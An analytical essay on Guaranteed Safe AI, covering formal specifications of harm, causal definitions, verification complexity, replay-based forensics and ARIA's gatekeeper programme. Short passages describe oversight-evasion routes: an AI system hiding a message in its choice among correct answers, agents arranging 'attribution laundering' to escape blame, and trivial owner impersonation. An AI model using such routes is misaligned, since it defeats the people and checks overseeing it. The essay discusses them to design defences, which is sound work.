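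Observations can show that a model fails the requirement, as one poisoned villager would, but they can't show that a model meets it. Critics of GS AI expect the gaps to be large. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even if they had them, accurate data about starting conditions would be very hard to get. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds points out that much of human biology is unknown, including the function of recently discovered RNA in the gut.

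*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model does not need complete starting conditions if it can leave values open. This is a good answer when modellers know which variable they are uncertain about. They can allow for any arsenic level between two limits, but not for a substance they have never heard of.

*MDPs with Unawareness* (2010) formalizes a related problem, in which a decision-maker knows that her model is missing some possible actions and explores to find them. Its examples include people who learn a video game by trying moves without reading the instructions. Exploration is a poor way to find people the model leaves out, because it would reveal the village only after the plant had polluted its water.

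AI systems could help modellers look for people they have left out, but such systems have had trouble keeping track of the people around them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that the AI agents it studied had no "stakeholder model", a coherent picture of whom they serve, whom their actions might affect and what they owe each person. The agents' instructions named an owner, but the agents could not verify who the owner was, so impersonating the owner was trivial.

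People left out of a model may be better at noticing that it omits them. Dalrymple and colleagues say one benefit of GS AI is that regulators and the public can inspect and challenge a developer's assumptions. If the plant's developer published a map of the area the model covers, a villager could see that her house is outside that area.

### Missing routes and disputed victims

The village lies outside the model's boundary, and adding it is straightforward once somebody notices. A system can also hurt people who are in the model through a causal route that the model omits. If the controller lowers the water pressure at night to save energy, a fire engine may find too little water at the hydrant. The model includes outcome variables for the residents, but nothing in it connects water pressure to fires.

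Attackers have broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the model left out, as Dalrymple and colleagues mention. Other gaps in a model appear only after deployment. Once drivers are used to self-driving cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, which would undermine a safety assessment based on how people drove before.

Learned world models are especially likely to omit such routes. Wang and colleagues describe models that keep only the information needed to predict rewards. Such a model can represent two situations identically even though an action is dangerous in only one of them.

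Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, list ways a goal can fail to rule out a harmful side effect. The person writing the goal may not think of the effect, may misunderstand what a variable refers to, or may not know that the model has a variable for the effect. In these cases the model can still include the effect, so a program could find it and warn someone. No program can do this if the model has no vocabulary for the effect or wrongly treats it as impossible.

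People disagree about whether some possible victims should be included at all. The definitions can cover animals, because Beckers and colleagues don't require the utility function to be the affected individual's own. For a child who is refused ice cream, they suggest using the parent's utility function. Someone could likewise write a utility function for the river's trout, but whether trout belong in the specification can't be decided mathematically.

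Including future people in the model requires deciding how much later harm should count. Beckers and colleagues note that their use of utility connects harm to the debate about discounting the welfare of future generations. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an injury a century from now counts for about 5% as much as the same injury today, so a limit on total discounted harm would permit about twenty times as many such injuries then as now.

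People who exist only because of the system's action are even harder to account for. Suppose the controller decides which district gets a new water main, and this determines where families settle and so which children are born. A girl born in the chosen district has a mild illness from its lead pipes, but her life is well worth living. To calculate her counterfactual harm, the modeller needs her utility under the default, in which she never exists. If non-existence scores 0 and her life scores more, the harm is zero, but if non-existence has no score, the harm is undefined. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

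Causal harm avoids the problem only if the same girl would have been healthier under some other available action, such as replacing the pipes after her birth. A limit on bad outcomes would count her illness whether or not such an action exists, as long as the model has a variable for her. The modeller could create a variable for "the first child born at 12 Mill Lane", but that child might be a different person under different actions, and the comparison would treat them as the same person.

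### Adding up harm to many people

When the model includes several people, the specification has to combine the harms to them. Even a limit of "below one in a million" is ambiguous. If the limit applies to each of the town's 20,000 residents separately, the probability that the controller harms at least one of them could be as high as 1 in 50.

*Quantifying Harm* gives several reasons to doubt the obvious measure of total harm, which is the sum of each person's expected harm. The sum treats one person's unit of harm as equal to another's and ignores who the victims are. Suppose two policies each cause one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The sums are equal, but most people would object more to a policy whose victims all came from one poor minority than to one whose victims were chosen at random.

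A plain sum also ignores how a policy spreads risk. Harming one particular person for certain has the same expected total as giving each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm, but people find singling out a victim especially troubling. *Quantifying Harm* discusses a proposal by Heidari and colleagues to replace each probability p with a weight w(p) before adding, with w chosen to exaggerate small probabilities and shrink large ones.

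Such weights only partly capture the aversion to singling out a victim. If people treat a probability of 0.5 as 0.4, splitting the risk between two people scores 0.8, which is better than the score of 1 for harming one person for certain. But if they treat 1 in 1,000 as 1 in 100, spreading the risk over 1,000 people scores 10, which makes it look ten times worse than harming one person for certain.

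*Quantifying Harm* argues that adding up harms, even without weights, avoids some objections to adding up utilities. Suppose a hospital could save five patients by killing Billy, a healthy passer-by, for his organs. *Quantifying Harm* claims that if everyone's default is their current state of health, taking the organs harms Billy and leaving him alone harms nobody. But the paper's own definition of harm seems to imply that leaving Billy alone harms the five patients. They are alive now, so they fall below that default when they die, and taking Billy's organs would have saved them. The definition avoids this result only if the patients' default includes dying of their illnesses.

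The paper's fuller proposal is a model that lists every agent, with a utility function and a default for each, and the groups that a policy must not harm disproportionately. The total harm is the sum of the individual harms, plus a penalty α if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the population average by more than β.

Suppose the modellers of the water plant add the village, and releasing the contaminated water would do one unit of harm to each of 30 villagers. The average harm is 0.1 in the village and about 0.0015 in the whole population. If β is 0.05, the total is 30 + α, while the same harm spread evenly across both places would total 30. If the villagers are listed as agents but the village is not listed as a group, the total is 30 in both cases. If neither is listed, the total for releasing the water is 0. The fairness penalty therefore depends on lists that can leave people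 out, just as the rest of the model can.

The paper presents this as a sketch. One weakness is that α is a single penalty, so a policy that already harms one group disproportionately incurs no further penalty for doing the same to a second. A safety specification could set a separate limit for each person and each group, so that a policy that harmed any of them too much would fail even if the total harm were low.

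### Protecting people without listing them

A specification can also protect people whom nobody has listed. The water plant's specification could require that everything it releases into the river be clean enough to drink. This rule covers the village because it is based on the worst case outside the model, that somebody may be drinking the water. This over-approximation helps the villagers because it applies at the model's boundary. Widening the range of possible outcomes for the town's residents would not protect them.

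Dalrymple and colleagues call such rules conservative, meaning they are meant to be sufficient for safety but not necessary. One example is a requirement that an AI system have no incentive to influence any part of the external world. This rule would be useless for a water plant, whose purpose is to influence the external world, so somebody has to decide which effects to limit.

Some researchers avoid that decision by limiting every side effect. Klassen and colleagues define a side effect as any change in the real world that a plan causes but its goal does not explicitly prescribe. In one of their examples, a truck has to reach a factory but leaks oil, which a beaver and a raccoon cannot cross. If the truck drives straight to the factory, the oil blocks the animals' paths. The truck can still reach the factory and leave them more freedom to move by cleaning a few patches.

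They describe three measures that a planner could minimise. Two count the goals that the plan puts out of reach for other agents, which again requires a list of agents and their possible goals. The third counts how many of the model's variables the plan changes. It needs no list of victims, so it could protect the village if the model included the river but not the people beside it.

Counting changed variables makes the result depend on how the modeller divides up the world. If the model describes the river with one variable and the town's water supply with 500, polluting the whole river counts for less than slightly changing the flow in two pipes. The method also fails if the model leaves out the river. The truck example works because its designers included variables for oil.

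People can sometimes spot effects that a model can't represent. Klassen and colleagues mention a method in which a planner produces a varied set of plans and a person picks one. An engineer who knows the area might reject any plan that releases arsenic into the river, even if the model doesn't include arsenic. But this kind of review is too slow for a controller that acts every few seconds.

A proof can close at least one route by which an AI system could affect people outside the model, without modelling those people. An AI system that proposes solutions could hide a message in its choice among several correct answers. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests proving that a solution is unique as well as correct. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so it conveys at most one bit of information. This works when a problem has a single correct answer, or when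 people can add requirements until only one is left.

### Shorter deployments and run-time checks

Limiting how long a system runs reduces what the model has to cover. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the probability of a model error is at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of error per day, this lower bound is about 97% for a month and 69% for a year.

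This calculation suits errors that may or may not occur on a given day, such as a faulty sensor reading. If the model omits a village, the error is present from the first day, so ε is 1 for any specification that covers the villagers, and shortening the deployment does not help. A short time limit can also hide harm, because arsenic may take years to cause disease and a proof that covers only one month can exclude every case that appears later. The specification therefore has to limit the contamination left at the end of the month as well as the illness during it.

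Run-time checks may also fail to reveal that the model leaves out the village. A monitor can detect an omission only if it affects something the monitor measures. If all the sensors are in the plant and the town, their readings will match the model's predictions even while the villagers drink arsenic.

Klassen and colleagues suggest monitoring for side effects during execution, as well as checking whether the goal is still achievable. For the water plant, this could mean testing the river and collecting medical records from the surrounding district, including places the model doesn't cover. River tests would detect a problem much faster than medical records. If the village averages 6 cases of some illness a year and arsenic raises that to 9, doctors might not notice for years, because an ordinary year has about a 15% chance of 9 or more cases.

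Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* proposes that whoever deploys a system should first validate its learned environment for the intended use, and that the system should behave safely in conditions the environment omitted, simplified or misrepresented. It also raises the question of who can stop a deployment when the evidence proves inadequate. For the villagers, having someone with that power may matter more than any sensor. They could report discoloured water or sickness long before the plant's data showed a problem, but their reports would help only if somebody was obliged to listen and could switch the plant to a backup.

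### Is a complete definition of harm impossible?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification can capture harm completely, however much effort goes into it. Let O be the true classification of cases as harmful or harmless, and I the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about whether a case is harmful before consulting the specification. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's central theorem is

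I(O; I) < H(O)

so some uncertainty always remains. The main premise is that harm is *external* to the specification, meaning that something outside the formal system determines what counts as harm. The proof sketch says that because O is external, it contains information that I lacks. A perfect specification would determine O fully, which contradicts this.

The argument assumes its conclusion. A system can have full information about a fact external to it. People defined even numbers long before computers existed, yet a program that checks the last digit classifies every whole number correctly. The theorem's strict inequality, I(O; I) < H(O), also fails if every case is harmless, because H(O) is then 0 and mutual information cannot be negative. When Young describes how to test the theorem, he replaces this with I(O; I) ≤ H(O), which is true of any two variables, so no test could refute it.

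Young's empirical case is stronger. People disagree about what counts as harm, and they recognise new kinds over time. In one of Young's examples, a robot follows all its rules but causes psychological harm, which its designers had not classified as harm. The water plant's specification likewise omits which actions poison the villagers. Most real specifications will have such gaps. Young acknowledges that the proof relies on assumptions about formal systems and external reference that others could challenge.

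Even if the theorem were true, it would not rule out specifications that are stricter than harm. A safety proof needs every harmful action to violate the specification, but harmless actions may violate it too. Suppose 10 of 100 equally likely actions are harmful. One specification forbids 40 actions, including all 10 harmful ones. Another forbids 9 of the harmful actions and nothing else. Young proposes measuring alignment by the ratio I(O; I)/H(O), with a lower ratio meaning a more dangerous system:

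| Specification | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions forbidden | I(O; I)/H(O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids 40 actions, including all the harmful ones | 0 | 30 | 0.31 |
| Forbids 9 of the harmful actions | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Forbids everything | 0 | 90 | 0 |

The only specification that permits a harmful action has the highest ratio. The ratio is higher when a specification better distinguishes harmful actions from harmless ones. This matters for usefulness, but a cautious specification can be safe even if it distinguishes them poorly.

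The hard part is finding out whether a strict specification forbids every harmful action. A rule that the plant's discharge must be clean enough to drink protects the village from arsenic and many poisons nobody has thought of, but it would not stop the controller from flooding the village with clean water.

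## How much computation does checking for harm take?

Even if a world model includes everyone a system could affect, and its variables match what people mean by harm, a verifier still has to do the calculation. The amount of computation depends on the question. An accident investigator asks whether one action harmed someone in one known context. Computing the probability of harm requires answering that question for every context and combining the answers. Proving a bound for a policy that acts repeatedly requires covering every situation it may meet, including those its own earlier actions bring about.

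### One known context

Calculating counterfactual harm in a known context takes little computation. The verifier solves the equations once with the actual action and once with the default, then compares the utilities. The simplified definition from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires solving the equations one more time for each alternative action.

Checking for causal harm takes more computation because of the set W, the variables that the test holds at their actual values. Any set might be the one that reveals the cause, so a computer may have to test them all. With 20 candidate variables there are about a million sets, and a computer that tests a billion sets a second finishes in about a millisecond. With 100 candidates there are about 10^30 sets, and the same computer needs about 40 trillion years.

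A cleverer method may do better in many cases, but probably not in all of them. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For example, it may be hard to find true and false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true, but it is easy to check proposed values. The hardest problems in NP are called *NP-complete*. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Halpern proves that deciding whether the value of a single variable caused an outcome is NP-complete.

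The proof turns any formula about switches into a question about causation. Let X₀ be a master switch that turns on all the others, and let Y be 1 if X₀ is on and the formula is true. In the actual context, every switch is off and Y is 0. X₀ being off is a cause of Y = 0 exactly when the formula can be made true by turning on X₀ while holding some of the other switches (possibly none) off. A method that always decided causation quickly could therefore also quickly decide whether a given formula can be made true.

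If the suspected cause combines several variables, condition AC3 also requires that no smaller part of it passes the same test, and the problem becomes *DP-complete*. A problem is in DP if its answer is "yes" exactly when one NP question has the answer "yes" and another has the answer "no". For example, the largest group of mutual friends in a network has exactly ten members if there is a group of ten and no group of eleven. For causation, some set W must pass the test for the whole cause, and no set may pass it for a smaller part. One system's choice of action is a single variable, so the NP-complete case applies to it. The joint action of several systems can require the DP-complete test.

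Older versions of the definition were harder still to check. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) proves that under one of them, even the single-variable case belongs to a class above NP. Checking a proposed W could itself take a long search, because the outcome had to persist under many combinations of other settings.

Beckers and colleagues note that deciding harm is at least as hard as deciding causation. A verdict of harm has a short proof, but a safety specification requires a verdict of no harm, which has no short proof in general unless NP = coNP, and few computer scientists believe that.

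The verifier needs to run the search only in contexts where a person's outcome is below the default, because H1 fails in all others. It can also ignore every variable that the action doesn't influence, since holding such a variable at its actual value changes nothing.

### Will models of harm be small?

Beckers and colleagues don't expect the complexity to matter in practice. They think models of harm will have few variables with few possible values, or that the same small model will describe many people, so a computer can check every possibility. The case of Bob and the safety fence has three variables besides the action and the outcome, which makes eight sets.

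This seems right for a dispute after an accident, when engineers can build a model around the event in question. It is less convincing for GS AI, because the modellers have to build the model before anyone knows which event will matter. If a delivery robot's world model updates ten variables every second, it has 600 after a minute, and an early turn of the wheels can influence most of them. Using the same small model for many customers doesn't shorten a long chain of events. Cutting the large model down for each possible accident is risky, because simplifying a model can change what counts as a cause.

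Checking for harm with 100 variables may still be feasible. Programs often solve NP-complete problems with many thousands of variables, because practical problems tend to have a structure that the worst cases lack.

Richens and colleagues object that the causal definition is intractable except in simple models and unusable for their model of aripiprazole doses, in which doses and outcomes are continuous. The objection seems overstated, even though nobody can list every possible dose. The dose model has no variables between the dose and the outcome, so there is nothing to hold fixed. For a known patient whose outcome is below the default, causal harm depends only on whether some other dose would have worked better, which a computer can check by finding the highest point on the curve of outcome against dose. However, almost every patient would do slightly better on some other dose, so nearly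 everyone below the default would count as harmed.

For their own definition, Richens and colleagues derive a closed formula for expected harm in generalized additive models, a family that includes the dose model. Let m be the average improvement over a zero dose and s its standard deviation. In the dose model, the expected harm is

E[h] = s × n(m/s) − m × Φ(−m/s)

where n is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution function. One line of arithmetic covers every context, but only because the difference between the two outcomes follows a normal distribution. A model of traffic offers no such shortcut.

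### Adding up the contexts

A model with 30 yes-or-no background variables has about a billion contexts, and one with 100 has about 10^30. A verifier can often avoid checking them one by one. *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Han, Chen and Darwiche, 2022) analyses a method that uses a *twin network*, which has one copy of the background variables and two copies of every other variable.

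For the dry forest, the twin network has two matches, two lightning strikes and two fires, and both copies share the same background pair (i, j). The verifier enters the burnt forest and the spent match as evidence in one copy, removes the match in the other, and computes the probability that the second forest survives. This probability is 0.9, the same as when we listed the contexts. To calculate harm, the verifier sets the system's action in one copy and the default action in the other.

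A standard algorithm works through the network one variable at a time, summing over each variable's values and storing the result in a table covering the variables that interact with it. The amount of computation depends mainly on the size of the largest table. If the algorithm takes the variables in the best order, that table covers w + 1 variables, where w is the network's *treewidth*, a measure of how interconnected the network is. A chain in which each event depends only on the one before has a treewidth of 1, however long it is.

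Han and colleagues prove that the twin network's treewidth is at most 2w + 1, because each table needs to cover at most the original variables and their copies. The size of the largest table is therefore at most squared. If w is 10, a table of 2,048 entries grows to at most about 4 million, which is easy to store. If w is 30, a table of 2 billion entries could grow to 5 billion billion, which is too many to store. So computing counterfactual harm is practical when ordinary predictions take very little computation, but a model that is already near a computer's limits may become unusable. The increase is often smaller than the worst case. Han and colleagues tested random networks of 50 to 300 variables, with and without the extra background variables typical of causal models. The widths they found for the twin networks were always less than double the originals, and often far less.

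The bound extends to more than two worlds. For N worlds, the treewidth is at most N(w + 1) − 1. Under the simplified definition, checking a system with five available actions requires five worlds. Checking for causal harm can require another world for every set W, so the bound soon becomes too large to be useful.

Sampling is an alternative that takes less computation. The verifier draws contexts at random, runs the model with each action in each context, and counts how often the system's action does harm. But even 3 million pairs of runs without harm give only 95% confidence that the probability of harm is below one in a million, which is useful evidence but not a sound upper bound.

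### When several models fit the evidence

Twin networks require a complete structural causal model. If modellers have only experimental results and some assumptions, the verifier has to show that the bound on harm holds in every structural causal model that fits both. Logicians call this a *validity* problem. Its counterpart, *satisfiability*, is the problem of deciding whether at least one model fits a set of formulas.

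*From Probability to Counterfactuals* (Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues, 2024) determines how hard satisfiability is for each layer of Pearl's hierarchy. The difficulty depends on what the formulas may contain, such as a *compact sum*, which uses one symbol to average over many variables. Without it, averaging over 100 yes-or-no variables could mean writing out 10^30 terms.

| Formulas may use | Seeing | Doing | Imagining |
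|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | NP | NP | NP |
| Addition and compact sums | NP^PP | PSPACE | NEXP |
| Addition, compact sums and multiplication | succ-∃R | succ-∃R | succ-∃R |

NP^PP combines a search with counting. Problems in PSPACE need only moderate memory but may need enormous time. For problems in NEXP, even writing down a proposed solution can take exponentially long. *The Hardness of Reasoning about Probabilities and Causality* (van der Zander, Bläser and Liśkiewicz, 2023) introduced the class succ-∃R, which is at least as hard as NEXP. Validity problems are complete for the corresponding complement classes, in which "yes" and "no" answers are swapped.

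The middle row suggests that a specification about harm takes more computation to verify than one about the effects of single actions, if the classes differ, as most researchers assume. But modellers often want to assume that two things are independent, as a patient's allergy and robustness were in the example of two treatments. Independence means that one probability is the product of two others, so the formulas need multiplication, which is the case in the bottom row. There, all three layers are equally hard, so switching to a single-world specification doesn't make verification easier in the worst case.

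*Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (Bläser and Dörfler, 2025) proves that knowing the causal diagram doesn't make the worst case easier either. With addition and compact sums, specifying the diagram raises the complexity of "doing" from PSPACE to NEXP, the same level as "imagining".

These results apply to the hardest formulas, and some questions about harm are trivial to answer. If we know only the survival rates with and without a treatment, we can calculate the largest possible harm with one line of arithmetic. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger, 2025) gives the first efficient algorithms for some counterfactual formulas, with running times that depend on quantities such as the treewidth and the number of variables. These algorithms give the small-model reply some support, provided that the models are small.

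### Certificates for every situation

A policy that acts many times can meet far more situations than anyone could check separately. A certificate can cover them all with one argument. Take the delivery robot whose chance of a collision is at most 1 in 1,000 on each trip. Let B be k/1,000 when k trips remain and there has been no collision, and let B be 1 after a collision. On the next trip, the average value of B is at most

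1/1,000 + (k − 1)/1,000 = k/1,000

so B never rises on average. A standard theorem then says that the probability of a collision is at most B's starting value, which is 0.1 for a hundred trips. This is slightly looser than the exact worst case of 0.095. But the checker only has to confirm one inequality, and doesn't have to follow every possible sequence of trips. For a complicated system, finding a suitable B can be very hard, while checking it stays fairly easy.

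The same technique works for cross-world properties if the model has structural equations, because the verifier can treat the two worlds as one larger system. Computer scientists check hyperproperties this way, by running two copies of a program side by side.

Suppose the robot's default is to take a different route. On each trip, its brakes have an 8 in 10,000 chance of failing, which would cause a collision on either route, and roadworks have a 2 in 10,000 chance of causing a collision on the chosen route only. The robot does harm if it collides on the chosen route but would not have collided on the default route. Let B now be 2k/10,000 while neither copy of the robot has collided, 1 if only the actual one has, and 0 once the default one has. B again never rises on average, and starts at 0.02. The certificate therefore limits the probability of harm to 2%, although collisions could occur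 in nearly 10% of such deployments.

Neither Richens and colleagues nor Beckers and colleagues give a certificate of this kind. The task is also harder than the example suggests, because B has to work for every pair of states the two worlds can reach, and the worlds may diverge widely. For causal harm, the verifier would need further copies for the sets W. The split between brake failures and roadworks has to come from the structural equations, since it can't be worked out from the overall collision rate.

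### Replaying what AI agents did

Nobody has structural equations for a group of AI agents that exchange messages and use tools. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes using replays instead. A recorder outside the agents' control would store the random seeds, the model versions and every tool's response. After an incident, investigators would rerun the episode without one event, such as a message from one agent, and see how often the harm still occurred. Where exact replay is impossible, they would estimate the event's effect from repeated runs, with a 95% interval.

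Removing one event isn't enough to identify a cause in cases of preemption, such as when three agents are each ready to make the same fraudulent payment. Sardianos and colleagues use the term *attribution laundering* for deliberately arranging this so that no agent is a but-for cause. They counter it with Halpern's definition of causation, which holds some recorded events fixed, such as the other two agents' inaction. An event counts as a cause if, for some set of fixed events, the lower end of the interval for its effect exceeds a threshold the investigators declare.

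They consider the replays to be the main computational burden, but the number of combinations determines how many replays investigators need. There are about 167,000 ways to choose up to 3 of 100 events to hold fixed. With 100 replays for each, investigating one suspicious message could take nearly 17 million replays.

The proposal therefore limits the size of the sets. If the search finds nothing, investigators may report only that they found no cause within the limit, and may not treat this as exoneration. Sardianos and colleagues stress that even the causes investigators do find carry sampling error and "are not certificates". They think the biggest gap is that nobody has established when a replay is valid, particularly if a company changes its model without notice. HANSARD is also only a design. Replays could help people investigate harm and improve their world models, but a proof before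 deployment has to cover events that nobody has recorded.

### What AI-written proofs change

When Dalrymple planned to have AI systems search for proofs, it was uncertain whether they could find long, difficult ones. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, Alpöge worked on it for about six weeks with the company's AI model, Claude, and doesn't yet understand all of the proof's arguments.

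The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independently written checker accepted all of it in under 28 minutes. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Dalrymple planned the same division of labour between finding and checking proofs for GS AI. A proof about a robot's controller probably requires fewer new ideas than the Riemann hypothesis did, so the difficulty of finding proofs is now a much weaker objection to GS AI.

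Proving a single statement such as the Riemann hypothesis would not change worst-case complexity, which describes how the work grows over a whole family of problems. Some problems in NEXP provably take exponential time for any solver. If "no harm" verdicts have no short proofs in general, then for some harmless policies even the shortest proof is too long to write down, and a better search cannot help. Developers don't need to solve the worst case, so they can choose controllers and world models that are easy to verify, but those models may leave out complications that matter in reality.

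AI-written proofs also don't show that a specification is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) treats checking the statement and checking the proof as separate tasks. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. It was written before the proof existed, in a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The communities then put the statement in its own file and used two independent tools to confirm that it was the one Alpöge had proved.

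People could vet that statement without reading the 17 million lines, because it is short and mathematicians agree on what it means. The statement of a theorem about harm is much longer, because it includes the whole world model, the utilities, the defaults and the list of available actions. The same tools could confirm that a developer had proved exactly what the specification file contains. But if the file for Bob's car leaves out "alert the driver", the tools will still accept a proof about a car without that option.

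## What has been specified and verified in practice?

Dalrymple and colleagues describe eight problems that GS AI could solve, from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. Only the specification for household robots uses the word "harm", and it doesn't define the term. Most of the others replace harm with a property that is easier to write down. Dalrymple and colleagues think this is often possible for a system with one task, but that general-purpose assistants may need a broad definition of harm.

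### Narrow substitutes for harm

In the first example, a language model translates programs from C, in which memory errors are common, into Rust, which prevents most of them. The Rust program must be equivalent to the C program and must not contain specified kinds of security flaw. The world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do.

Program equivalence is close to a no-harm property. If an old program and its replacement always produce the same outputs at the same times, and affect the world only through those outputs, then switching to the replacement changes nothing for anybody. If the default is to keep running the old program, the switch therefore causes zero counterfactual harm in every structural causal model, and the verifier can prove this without modelling people.

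But the old program's faults also count as harmless. If the C code in an infusion pump uses milligrams where it should use micrograms, a perfect translation delivers the same overdose. Dalrymple and colleagues also require equivalence only for the "relevant program state", which might not include timing. A brake controller that gives the right output half a second late can kill someone. The two requirements can also conflict, because fixing a security flaw changes the program's behavior on some inputs.

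For self-driving cars, the specification is a *rulebook*, a set of rules with a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Each rule assigns a value to any way of driving. In Bob's case, a rulebook could rank "don't hit another vehicle" first, then "don't hit a barrier", then "stay in your lane". Steering into the fence breaks only the two lower rules, while doing nothing breaks the top one, so the car steers. The rulebook gives the sensible answer without a default or a theory of causation, because whoever writes it decides in advance which collisions are worse.

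The rulebook covers only anticipated harms. Suppose a passenger has a heart attack as the car approaches a hospital entrance where stopping is prohibited, and the car drives on to a legal stopping place half a mile away. The car has broken none of its rules, but under the causal definition it harmed her if the delay left her worse off and her default is good health. The full rulebook also applies only in listed scenarios. In other scenarios, a backup system has to meet a smaller core specification, using a world model that makes fewer assumptions.

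In the third example, an AI system for companies that make DNA to order would reject sequences that could be used to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances that damage health, and accept those with beneficial uses. Whether a sequence could be used in these harmful ways depends on what customers might do, so verification requires a narrower criterion.

Defenders of GS AI have suggested testing viruses only for whether they can enter human cells. Sceptics had objected that nobody could predict how dangerous a virus is without simulating an entire human body at the molecular level. The defenders reply that predicting the course of an illness might require that much detail, but ruling out infection does not, because a virus first has to get into a cell. The verifier would pair each protein that the virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells and model whether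 the pair could let the virus in. Each simulation would cover a patch of membrane only about 100 nanometres in radius. With 30 viral proteins and 5,000 surface proteins, the test would require 150,000 simulations, which is a lot of computation but much less than simulating a whole body.

The defenders accept that this test would reject some useful gene therapies. It would also pass some dangerous sequences, such as those for a toxin that can kill without a virus to carry it, or for a virus that infects only wheat but could cause a famine. Checking the pairs separately might also miss a virus like HIV, which uses two different surface proteins to enter a cell.

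The narrow screening rule is better than a definition of harm in one respect, because it blocks the sale of a dangerous virus even if a rival company would fill the order. In that case, selling the virus does no counterfactual harm compared with refusing, since the customer would have got it anyway.

### ARIA's gatekeeper

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to try GS AI on real systems. In the 2024 plan, Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI agent's behaviour and keep the agent within agreed limits. The programme was to demonstrate the gatekeeper in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, and to improve on the performance and robustness of existing operations.

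The plan's example of a no-harm specification compares the AI controller with doing nothing and limits the chance of harming at least one person to 1 in 10,000. The formula uses the same setting of everything unknown about the world in both cases, and this setting plays the role of a context. "Harmed" appears in the formula only as a name, which Dalrymple leaves modellers to define in the same language as the world model.

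The demonstrations would probably have avoided the hardest definitions of harm. Dalrymple wanted early applications in areas where scientists broadly agree on how things work, measurements are available, and small differences in starting conditions don't greatly change the outcome. A power grid can meet those criteria, unlike the effect of a chatbot's advice on somebody's marriage.

In April 2025 the programme was still following the plan. Nine teams were to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA (2025) also planned to give one organisation £18 million for the machine-learning work, which included training AI systems to build world models and search for proofs.

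ARIA cancelled that grant late in the year, shortly before the application deadline. Dalrymple explained the decision in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each new frontier model had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, so many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop would probably arrive soon without it. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that link power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

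ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical projects, in which software controls physical processes, but let existing projects finish. The original aim was to show a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat interface. This aim was based on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk systems openly available, which ARIA now considers falsified.

Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann's thesis, published in May 2026, moves the £18 million to modelling languages, databases and proof checkers that many AI agents would use. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and wants the programme to make society more resilient instead.

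For proofs about harm, the loss of the gatekeeper matters more than the shift in funding. The gatekeeper would have checked an agent's behaviour against a specification before the agent could affect anyone, and that specification could have been a no-harm one. A verified firewall protects people from one kind of attack, whoever launches it, but it doesn't constrain what an AI system does to its own users.

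Ammann's thesis still lists counterfactual queries among the specifications the tools should support. Its example, a limit on harm relative to doing nothing, can refer to two different quantities. The tools may be able to represent the contexts such a query needs, since the 2024 plan named structural causal models among the languages the programme hoped to unify. Where the causal structure is uncertain, as in epidemiology, Ammann suggests that verification may have to show that a model is consistent rather than correct. That would not be enough to prove no harm, because consistent models can imply different amounts of harm from the same treatment.

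### What the projects are proving

ARIA's August 2026 list includes 22 projects on the theory behind the tools and marks 15 of them as active. None of the titles mentions harm or counterfactuals, though a title is weak evidence of what a project covers. One project studies supermartingale certificates, which bound a risk using a quantity that never rises on average, like the one that limited the delivery robot's collisions. Such certificates could help prove a limit on harm if somebody supplied a definition of harm and the structural equations.

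ARIA's programme page reports no proof of any counterfactual query. The application it describes in most detail is the supply of medicines. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses for AI. Writing a specification takes this much groundwork before anyone can state a theorem.

ARIA's new funding goes to cybersecurity. In May 2026, ARIA offered £20 million for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, and for a team to attack the resulting software. It is now backing eight projects with £22 million. Their goals range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

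Formal verification has a good record in practice. In HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, verified components withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. One of those components was seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, and ARIA is betting that AI can now do such work much faster. The proofs covered only what the software does, so they did not rule out physical harm, such as the helicopter crashing into a house.

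ARIA limits its argument for starting with cybersecurity to "pure cyber", in which attackers can only send bits through wires. The ways into a system are then bounded, so engineers can in principle describe them all. Harm is harder to specify because there is no such limit on the ways to hurt a person.

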